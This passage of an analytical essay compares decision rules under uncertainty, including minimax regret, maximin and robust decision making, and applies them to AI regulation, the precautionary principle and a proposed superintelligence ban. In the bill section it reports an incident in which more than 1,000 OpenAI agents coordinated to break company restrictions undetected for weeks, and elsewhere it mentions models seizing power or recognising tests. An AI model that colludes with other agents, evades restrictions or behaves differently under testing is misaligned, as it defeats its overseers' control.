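| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | −60.0 | −44.8 | −35.0 | Licensing |

The best policy changes when the probability of a severe risk rises from 5 to 10 percent. Current evidence cannot establish which figure is correct, so two officials who agree on every payoff could still reasonably vote for different policies.

### Can anyone avoid probabilities?

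Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, reply that the government will be using probabilities anyway. Suppose licensing has an even chance of working if the risk is severe. A reporting duty then beats no rule only if the probability of a severe risk is above about 9 percent, and licensing beats a reporting duty only if that probability is above about 78 percent. An official who refuses to name a probability but votes for licensing is acting as if the probability were at least 78 percent. It would be better to state the figure, because colleagues could then question it.

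The statistician Leonard Savage gave this view a mathematical foundation in 1954. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions of consistency behaves as though they were maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. (Strictly, they maximise expected utility, which measures how much they value each outcome.)

However, some choices would not be the best under any set of probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with three options and three scenarios. The first option costs 4, 3 and 3, the second costs 0, 5 and 2, and the third costs 5, 0 and 0. A planner who wants to limit the worst possible cost will choose the first. But tossing a coin between the other two would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average, which is less in every scenario. Therefore, whatever the probabilities are, at least one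 of those two must have a lower expected cost than the first option. Bayesians would say that the planner has made a mistake, and they are probably right if the planner makes many such decisions.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, raises a different objection, which is that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are inferred from a person's choices and need not have any connection with the real world. The 78 percent therefore reflects the official's vote rather than anything about AI. It is still worth calculating, because an official who finds the figure absurd has good reason to reconsider the vote.

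### Three rules without probabilities

Maximax means choosing the policy with the best possible outcome. The best outcomes here are 0 for no rule, −2 for reporting and −20 for licensing, so the government would choose no rule. Hardly anyone defends maximax for public policy, but people come close to it when they argue for a policy only by describing how well things could go.

Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100, −90 and −120, so the government would adopt the reporting duty, at −90. Maximin rules out licensing, the strictest policy, because a failed licensing system leaves the country worse off than any other outcome on the list. This might surprise the many people who read the precautionary principle as a form of maximin and expect it to favour the strictest policy.

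Savage criticised maximin in 1951 for its pessimism and suggested minimax regret. The regret of a policy in a given state is how much worse it does than the best policy for that state:

regret = best payoff available in that state − payoff of the chosen policy

If the risk is severe and licensing works, the best available payoff is −30. No rule gives −100, so its regret is 70.

| Policy | Risk mild | Risk severe, licensing works | Risk severe, licensing fails | Maximum regret |
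|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Reporting duty | 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Licensing | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

This rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is licensing. Applying the three rules to the same table therefore gives three different policies, so a government that says only that it is "being cautious" hasn't said which policy it would adopt.

Maximin can also lead to strange choices when every policy does badly in some scenario. Suppose we add a fourth state in which a disaster happens whatever the government does, with payoffs of −1,000 for no rule, −1,001 for reporting and −1,005 for licensing. Maximin now favours no rule because its worst payoff is one point better than reporting's, in a state where policy makes almost no difference. Minimax regret still favours licensing, since the regrets in the new state are only 0, 1 and 5.

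Anderson and Zachary make the same criticism of maximin. They compared it with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing costs uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin, which limits the worst cost, and 0.329 under minimax regret. This advantage is small, and it may not hold for real policy problems, where costs are not drawn at random.

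### An option that nobody chooses

The main defect of minimax regret is that its recommendation can depend on options that the government would never adopt. Suppose a campaign group proposes halting advanced AI development. The payoff is −110 if the risk is mild. If the risk is severe, the payoff is −35 if licensing would have worked and −40 if it would have failed. The proposal raises the best available payoff in the last case from −90 to −40, so every other policy has 50 points more regret there.

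| Policy | Risk mild | Risk severe, licensing works | Risk severe, licensing fails | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Reporting duty | 2 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Licensing | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Halt | 110 | 5 | 0 | 110 |

The halt has the highest maximum regret, so the government rejects it. But adding the halt to the options has changed the recommended policy from licensing to reporting, although nothing about either policy has changed.

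This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a usual condition of consistent choice, and lets lobbyists manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, somebody can get it chosen by adding a suitable new option. A lobbyist who wanted no rule could propose a large subsidy for AI with payoffs of 100, −200 and −200. The maximum regrets would become 100 for no rule, 102 for reporting, 120 for licensing and 170 for the subsidy, so the option of no rule would win.

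Defenders of the rule can reply that the halt shows the harm from a failed licensing system was avoidable, which makes the failure more regrettable. The economist Jörg Stoye has also set out eight conditions, including weaker versions of independence, that together imply minimax regret. Whether the original independence condition matters more than avoiding regret is a question of judgement, but a rule that lobbyists can manipulate is risky in public decisions whatever its philosophical merits. A government that uses it should settle the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets, and leave out any it could not or would not adopt.

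### Manski's case for minimax regret

Manski, an economist, nevertheless thinks minimax regret suits public policy well. He starts by criticizing "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions based on assumptions nobody can defend. Stronger assumptions give more precise answers but are less credible. If the evidence shows only that a policy's effect lies within a range, analysts should report the range, and the government needs a decision rule that works with ranges.

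Relying on a single best estimate can hide large differences in risk between policies. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary policies that both yield about 20 points at the best estimate. Across the plausible range of the uncertain quantity, the first yields from about 6 to 69 points and the second from about 16 to 24. Maximin favours the second because its worst result is better. Minimax regret favours the first because choosing the second could mean missing more than 50 points.

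Maximin can also make evidence irrelevant. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a government that knows how well off people are under its current policy but has only their votes on whether they prefer a new one. Votes show who would gain but not how much, so the new policy could always turn out worse. A government following maximin would therefore keep the old policy however people voted. Under minimax regret, if average welfare is now 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the government would switch once more than 60 percent of people preferred the new policy.

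Manski also values minimax regret because it accounts for both adopting a useless new policy and rejecting a good one, and weights each mistake by how much would be lost. A conventional statistical test guards mainly against the first mistake and less against the second, and it doesn't take the size of the loss into account.

When a government can treat different people or firms differently, minimax regret often recommends doing some of each. Suppose a regulator can give employers that use hiring software either a familiar audit, which finds between 50 and 60 percent of faults, or a new one, which finds between 40 and 80 percent. Giving everyone the familiar audit could mean missing out on 30 percentage points (80 − 50). Giving everyone the new one could mean losing 20 (60 − 40). Manski's formula for the share that should get the new audit is:

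30 / (30 + 20) = 60 percent

With this split, the regulator's average loss would be at most 12 points, whichever audit turns out to be better. Under maximin, everyone would get the familiar audit, because 50 is higher than 40. The split would also let researchers compare two groups.

This works only if one firm's treatment doesn't affect the results for others, as Manski acknowledges. That assumption is reasonable for hiring software but not for licensing frontier models, since licensing half of the developers would do little good if a terrorist could use a model from the other half.

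Manski presents minimax regret as a "reasonable" rule, not the one correct rule. When no policy is best in every state of the world, a government can at most call its choice reasonable, and maximin or an honest expected-value calculation may be reasonable too.

### Whoever writes the list

Decision rules that don't use probabilities depend heavily on which states are listed as possible. The table below gives the recommended policy after changes to the original example. In the added medical scenario, the risk is mild and licensing delays an important new treatment, with payoffs of 0, −2 and −60.

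| Change to the list | Maximax | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No rule | Reporting duty | Licensing |
| Remove "licensing fails" | No rule | Licensing | Licensing |
| Add the medical delay | No rule | Reporting duty | Reporting duty |
| Add the unavoidable disaster | No rule | No rule | Licensing |
| Add the halt as an option | No rule | Reporting duty | Reporting duty |

A supporter of licensing who wrote the list of scenarios could leave out the one where licensing fails, and an opponent could add the one with the delayed treatment. The problem is that neither would have to say how probable these scenarios are. An expected-value calculation also needs a list, but adding a very improbable scenario usually changes the result little unless the options' payoffs in that scenario differ enormously.

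National Grid, which operated Great Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Too little capacity would risk blackouts, and too much would waste money. The company considered 19 scenarios and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary showed that only the two most extreme scenarios, one at either end, determined this figure. The other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting it, as long as they did not become more extreme than those two.

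Buying more capacity increases regret in the scenario that needs the least and reduces it in the scenario that needs the most. Maximum regret is smallest where the two regret curves cross. A planner who sets one quantity therefore relies on at most two scenarios, and one who sets *n* quantities relies on at most *n* + 1, provided the cost curves have a suitable shape.

In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel raised concerns about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid choosing probabilities largely replace that problem with the problem of choosing extreme scenarios. In AI policy, the deciding scenarios would probably be one in which AI is harmless and regulation ruins the industry, and another in which regulation prevents an AI catastrophe. Interest groups have the most reason to exaggerate these two scenarios.

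Averaging across scenarios makes a choice less dependent on the extremes, but it reintroduces probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across competing models, mainly by their maximum regret but also by their average regret. Choosing the policy with the lowest average regret always gives the same answer as choosing the one with the lowest average cost, so it implicitly treats all the scenarios as equally probable.

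### Using a range of probabilities

Many governments have only partial knowledge of the probabilities. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility for this situation. The decision-maker lists every set of probabilities that seems credible, works out each policy's expected value under each set, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

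The rule helps explain a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if that probability is below one half, the probability of drawing black must be above one half. This preference makes sense if people consider many possible mixtures and judge each bet by the mixture that is worst for it.

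Suppose the government has three advisers, each of whom holds one of the three sets of probabilities in the expected-value table above. The lowest expected values are −60 for no rule, −44.8 for reporting and −35 for licensing, so the government would choose licensing. If it then consults a fourth adviser, who agrees that the risk is probably severe but thinks licensing would probably fail, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, the lowest values become −60, −52.8 and −71, and the government would switch to reporting. The choice under this decision rule therefore depends on which advisers the government consults.

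The rule is the same as maximising expected value if the list contains only one set of probabilities, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible set. Even imprecise evidence can move a government from maximin towards maximising expected value. Suppose the advisers agree only that licensing, if needed, is at least as likely to work as to fail. The lowest expected values are then −100 for no rule, −80 for reporting and −75 for licensing, so the government would choose licensing, whereas under maximin it would choose reporting.

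Anderson and Zachary similarly suggest that planners could agree an extreme scenario is less probable than the ordinary one it is based on, without assigning a probability to either. This seems a good compromise for AI policy. Experts who would never agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on which of two catastrophes is more likely, and an extreme scenario could no longer determine the choice of policy by itself. The rule remains pessimistic, though, because planners would still judge each policy only by the least favourable credible view.

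### Robust decision making

All of these rules take the list of policies as given. Robust decision making, or RDM, is a method for improving the policies themselves. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it after arguing in the 1980s about whether computer simulations of war were useful if they could not predict a war. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, covers RDM as one of five approaches to planning.

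An analysis usually goes like this:

1. **Set out the decision.** Officials and the people affected agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt, what they are unsure about, and one or more models of how policies lead to results.
2. **Test each policy in many futures.** Analysts vary the uncertain factors and run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each policy. They don't have to say which futures are probable.
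3. **Find out where each policy fails.** Software searches the results for a short description of the futures in which a policy misses its goals, such as "demand grows quickly and a long drought occurs".
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** Officials see what each policy would cost and which failures it would prevent. They can then ask how probable a particular kind of failure would have to be to justify paying more.
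5. **Revise and repeat.** Analysts change the policies to deal with the failures they found, often by adding warning signs and a response to each, and then test the new versions.

Analysts consider probabilities late in the process, and only where they affect the choice. People who disagree about the future can also agree on a policy for different reasons.

In step 3 of the licensing example, the reporting duty would do badly when the risk is severe and licensing would have worked, and licensing would do badly when it fails. A revised policy might require reporting now and prepare a licensing law that takes effect only if specified warning signs appear. If its payoffs were −4, −45 and −92, its maximum regret would be 15, half that of immediate licensing. But this assumes the warning comes in time. If it came late and the middle payoff were −72, the maximum regret would be 42, and immediate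 licensing would again be the better choice under minimax regret.

Many analysts consider the most robust policy to be the one that performs acceptably, or keeps regret below some limit, in the largest number of futures. This is less pessimistic than looking only at the worst case, but counting futures can implicitly treat them as equally likely. Suppose the risk is mild in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures and severe in the rest. A policy that works only when the risk is mild will succeed in 90 percent of them. That figure depends on how analysts generated the futures, so it doesn't measure how likely the policy is to succeed.

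### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began studying whether it could meet their needs until 2060. They used robust decision making (RDM) to look for weaknesses in their plans. They could not agree on a single forecast, because historical records, older climate evidence and climate models suggested different flows.

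Analysts combined many possible flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would operate the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. They found that current management could miss the reliability goals for the lower part of the river if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep) and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million.

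With something specific to prepare for, planners put together four packages of measures such as desalination, waste water reuse and farm conservation. They then simulated managers adding the next measure whenever reservoir levels or recent flows dropped below a set point. In futures with declining supply, the two largest packages left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, but they could cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost roughly $5 billion and protected the lake less well. The states went on to develop measures that the analysis had identified as low-regret.

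The study also found many futures in which none of the packages was enough. According to follow-up work, planners who thought a severe decline in supply was about 30 percent likely would need to consider bigger changes, such as new pricing or water markets. This result is useful because only ranking the four packages would have identified the best one without showing that all four could fail.

None of this shows that the Colorado River states made better decisions than they would have with ordinary forecasts, because there was no control case.

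### Robust decision making for AI

People have proposed using RDM for AI policy several times, but no government or research group seems to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI law. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends using it to choose which emergency capabilities to build. Governments would favour capabilities that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) wants to test developers' safety frameworks in a similar way. These frameworks have triggers for action inside each company but contain little about what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed.

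One obstacle is the lack of a good model. Hydrologists know fairly well how a given amount of rain affects a reservoir, but much less is known about how a licensing law would affect developers' behaviour, or how their behaviour would affect harm. As supporters of RDM can point out, a model doesn't have to predict accurately to reveal a weakness, and analysts can run several rival models. But more runs won't reveal a possibility that all the models leave out. For now, a workshop in which officials test three versions of a law against thirty written scenarios would probably give a more honest picture of what is known than a large simulation, and be much cheaper.

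Another difficulty is that warning signs may leave governments too little time to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single estimate. It suggests triggers for revising those scenarios, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Reservoirs usually fall over several years, which gives managers time to respond. But a legislature might need a year to pass a law, and at the pace METR estimates, the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow about tenfold in that time. A trigger is therefore of little use unless the law that responds to it already exists.

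Somebody also has to choose the scenarios. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to each scenario on a list. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write the list, so that neither the companies nor a single agency controlled it. This is sensible, although technical experts may share blind spots. The panel could let critics of a policy add scenarios of their own, and publish the results with and without them. If the recommended policy changed, everyone could see which scenario caused the change and debate whether it deserved so much weight.

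Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns". This limit applies to every rule here, including expected value, because no panel can list possibilities that nobody has thought of. For example, California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

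## The precautionary principle

Many people who want governments to restrict AI before anyone has proved it dangerous appeal to the precautionary principle. The name covers several rules, mostly from environmental policy, that permit or require protection against serious harm before the harm is proved. These rules differ so much that two officials can both accept the principle and still disagree about many decisions.

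### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

The more demanding Wingspread version dates from a weekend meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998, according to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment's *Precautionary Principle*. The participants wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". According to SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, they also wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof, and wanted this approach applied to "all human endeavors".

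The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: the harm that triggers it, the evidence it requires and the response it prescribes.

| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Less than full proof of cause and effect, with no stated minimum |
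| Response | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions, and make the proponent prove its case |

The Rio Declaration only rules out lack of proof as a reason for inaction, so a government could follow it for decades without taking any precautions. Applied to AI, it would have stopped Governor Newsom from vetoing SB 1047 merely because nobody had proved that AI could cause mass casualties, but he could still have vetoed the bill for costing too much or being unlikely to work.

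When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Normally a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous to keep it off the market. Under the Wingspread Statement, the company has to show that its product is safe, as drug companies already do. This makes practical sense for AI, because developers hold most of the data and can run tests that outsiders can't. But the standard of proof matters just as much. Nearly every model would pass if a developer had to show only that its own tests found nothing alarming, while requiring proof that nobody could ever do serious harm with a model would amount to a ban, because no model could meet that standard.

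The strictest versions require the government to prevent the harm, usually through a ban or a moratorium. These have attracted most of the criticism.

### Does a strong version permit anything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. One such version forbids anything that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown it to be safe. An AI model that finds security holes in software might help criminals break into hospital computers, so the rule forbids releasing it. But if the developer withholds the model, hospitals may not find those holes before criminals do, so the rule forbids withholding it too.

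People who follow strong versions of the principle still reach decisions. According to Sunstein, they can do so because they notice only some of the risks, typically the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and treat the status quo as safe. The objection does not apply to Rio's version, which requires no particular policy. Sunstein considered such weak versions sensible but close to a truism.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel tried to find a middle position. He requires precautions to be proportionate, so that more severe and more plausible threats justify stronger measures. Proportionality includes a test of consistency. Officials choose a harm, a standard of evidence and a response, then use the same standard to check whether the response's side effects could cause that harm. If the rule that recommends a precaution also recommends against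 it, they have to change the rule or the precaution. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the cheapest.

Suppose officials want to delay a model by three months because testers have shown that it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen. The delay passes Steel's test if nobody has comparable evidence that waiting three months would lead to mass deaths. But if officials act on any conceivable route to disaster, the delay fails, because someone can always imagine an epidemic that the model would have stopped. Sunstein's objection is therefore strongest against versions of the precautionary principle that accept almost anything as evidence. When the evidence on both sides is about equally good, the precaution fails Steel's test, but this doesn't show that the alternative is better, so officials still have to compare the two.

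### Ruin

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and four co-authors proposed reserving the precautionary principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread worldwide. A gambler who loses everything cannot play again, so it makes little sense to average the gains over many rounds if a single loss ends the game.

An activity with a constant risk of ruin will almost certainly end in ruin if people repeat it often enough. If each model carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin after 1,000 models would be 63 percent.

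This arithmetic assumes that the risk never falls. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be only about 2 percent. The argument is therefore stronger against an endless series of ever more powerful models than against a dangerous period that ends once researchers learn to control them.

Somebody also has to decide which activities threaten ruin. Few biologists would put genetically modified crops in this category, but Taleb and co-authors do, and a government that agreed with them would never have approved golden rice. An AI system that nobody could control or switch off fits their definition much better than a crop does. The dispute is over whether developers will build such a system.

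### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked in 2006 when a government could reasonably choose its policy by looking only at the worst outcomes, as maximin requires. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner gave three conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious policy guarantees.
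- The other policies could have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner also required the outcomes to be realistic, to exclude far-fetched stories.

Advanced AI mostly meets the condition about probabilities, because researchers' estimates of the risk differ and there is no good way to tell whose to trust. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, but more than a third of respondents said at least 10 percent.

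Almost everyone would also call extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, unacceptable. But a developer abroad can cause either one despite a ban in one country, just as it can despite a licensing system. The ban's "guaranteed minimum" is then no better than the worst outcome of carrying on, so maximin gives the country little reason to stop.

The condition that the forgone benefits matter little is the most disputed. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 60 million more deaths. People who want a pause can reply that everyone would keep the AI they already have, that specialised medical systems could provide many of the benefits, and that humanity can still enjoy benefits that arrive ten years late, whereas extinction would rule out all future benefits. This is a good reply for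 humanity as a whole, but not for people who would die during the delay from illnesses that AI might have cured.

This condition is easy to defend for a delay of a few months between models, but much harder to defend for a permanent ban, under which the benefits would never arrive. Sunstein objected that Gardiner's principle is nearly trivial, because people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they have little to lose by doing so. The principle is still useful for AI because it shows that people who agree about the danger may disagree about how much they would give up to avoid it.

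### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against precaution

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject precaution on AI because they think nobody can estimate the risk. In a passage of *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful", because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

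In a related essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to forecast a risk. Insurers count similar events in the past, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check against results when the event is so rare. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

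Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against basing a law on someone's estimate of a 5 percent risk. Their case against precaution is weaker, because unreliable probabilities are one of Gardiner's conditions for being cautious. Nobody can show that a risk is negligible without being able to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues favour, since disclosure is useful even if there is no catastrophe to prevent.

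They would still disagree about expensive measures such as a ban. For those measures, Narayanan and Kapoor can ask how a government that no longer relies on probabilities would tell a serious threat from a frightening story.

### How plausible a threat has to be

If the mere possibility of a catastrophe were enough to require precautions, the principle would contradict itself. Manson pointed out that cuts in carbon emissions could conceivably cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. A government that acted on every such possibility would have to both cut emissions and not cut them.

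Weighting harms by their probability does not remove this difficulty when the harm is vast. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 expected deaths. Including 10¹⁶ people who might otherwise live in the future raises the total to about 10 million, which outweighs most of what governments normally do. Anyone could then dictate policy by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

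One solution is to ignore any risk below some minimum probability, though the choice of minimum is somewhat arbitrary. The minimum should apply to the whole programme of building advanced AI, not separately to each model, because small risks add up. A thousand independent risks of one in a million each make a combined risk of about one in a thousand, which a government would miss if it dismissed them one by one.

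Most people who worry about AI do not base their case on tiny probabilities. A 5 percent chance of extinction would exceed any sensible minimum for justifying precaution, but deep uncertainty makes it hard to say whether the true figure is anywhere near that.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) examines the same difficulty in the debate over whether AI systems might suffer. Advocates of precaution want to protect any system with a high enough chance of being sentient, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes as a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland objects that the margin of error is so wide that nobody can confidently place a system above or below the threshold. Others propose not building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, but people also disagree about which cases are uncertain. For example, some confidently rule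 out consciousness in today's language models, while others don't.

McClelland suggests asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier to answer than whether it is conscious. A system without such states cannot suffer either way.

Regulators could do something similar with catastrophic risk. They can't reliably estimate the chance that a model will try to seize power, but testers can find out whether it could break into a well-defended network when asked. If it couldn't, its goals matter less. Models may recognise such tests, but improving a test is much easier than settling a dispute about a 5 percent chance of extinction.

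There is also a legal reason to use capabilities as triggers. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a law cannot define forbidden AI as whatever might lead to human extinction, because courts need something they can identify before the harm occurs. It recommends clear thresholds and argues that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned concrete precursors of a weapon.

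### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

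Bernie Sanders's bill combines three precautionary rules. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

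| Rule | Trigger | What officials would have to show | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | AI that outperforms people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | The system has these abilities | Permanent ban |
| Precursor ban | Any of six listed traits, such as being able to automate AI research or deceive people | The system has one of the traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
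| Pause | Training with 10²⁵ or more operations | The amount of computation | Work stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

None of the three rules would require officials to prove that a system is likely to cause harm, though each would require them to prove something else about it. Congress would in effect have decided the question of harm by passing the bill. After the pause, the burden of proof would shift to developers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

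*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Reason* adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

As evidence of the danger, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the 1,000 or more OpenAI agents that coordinated to break the company's restrictions in July, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. It also mentions that people have used AI to create new viruses, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay work if their safeguards fell behind.

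The July incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents without noticing. It is much weaker evidence that a future system could disempower humanity, which would take far more than breaking into computers. Still, it makes that danger more plausible, probably enough to meet Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic. The companies' promises show that they once considered a halt reasonable in some circumstances, but the promises are not evidence of danger.

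The precursor rule is the broadest of the three. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw leading developers' current systems. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring "medical breakthroughs". But if the precursor rule covers every leading model, people would lose the AI they already have, which makes it much harder to argue that they would be giving up little.

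"Could lead to" is also a very low standard of evidence, and the bill does badly if we apply the same standard to it under Steel's consistency test. A ban in the United States alone could lead to a less careful developer abroad building superintelligence first. President Trump told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and leaders elsewhere may think the same. A rule strict enough to forbid every possible precursor would therefore forbid the ban too. Supporters could avoid this by demanding better evidence, such as test results showing that a particular trait makes a system hard to control. They would then ask whether there is equally good evidence that a ban would help reckless rivals.

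The pause is easier to defend than the permanent bans. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle asks governments to review precautions as the science develops. The pause has a built-in end, although opponents of AI could prolong it by keeping the new department understaffed. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

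### Whether the ban would work

Most versions of the precautionary principle require some evidence of a threat but no evidence that the response would reduce it. This is a serious gap, because a useless precaution imposes the same burdens as a useful one and may make people think the danger has passed. The Rio Declaration comes closest to requiring such evidence, since it refers to cost-effective measures and a measure that achieves nothing cannot be cost-effective.

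No country has tried banning superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from other bans. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they have since eliminated nearly all of them. Industry had affordable substitutes, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining. Two cases can't show how often bans succeed, but they suggest checking whether anyone would gain by cheating and whether others would notice.

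A government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance would have a strong reason to cheat, and no substitute would offer the same advantage. In this respect AI looks more like biological weapons than like refrigerants. Cheating may be easier to detect than it is with biological weapons, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But compute thresholds go out of date, and models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations may eventually do what the bill is meant to prevent.

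MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, stresses international agreements that governments can verify. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis of a different bill, MIRI also calls for disclosure before training begins, because a system could be dangerous while still inside the company. The Sanders-Casar bill would require plans before development and require the new department to pursue international agreements, but the pause and the bans would not depend on reaching one.

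Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without a ban, and a ban in the United States alone has a 20 percent chance of preventing it. The chance that the ban is both needed and effective is then 2 percent. Under the threshold formula, the benefit of preventing the catastrophe would have to be at least 49 times the loss from a ban that achieves nothing. If an international agreement raised the chance of prevention to 60 percent, the benefit would need to be only about 16 times the loss. Many people would say that the benefit of preventing extinction easily exceeds both thresholds, so a low chance of success doesn't defeat the case for a ban.

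A ban that removes 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk could still backfire by handing the lead to careless developers. If that raised the risk by more than 2 points, the ban would make a catastrophe more likely overall, and the case against it would grow stronger with the severity of the catastrophe.

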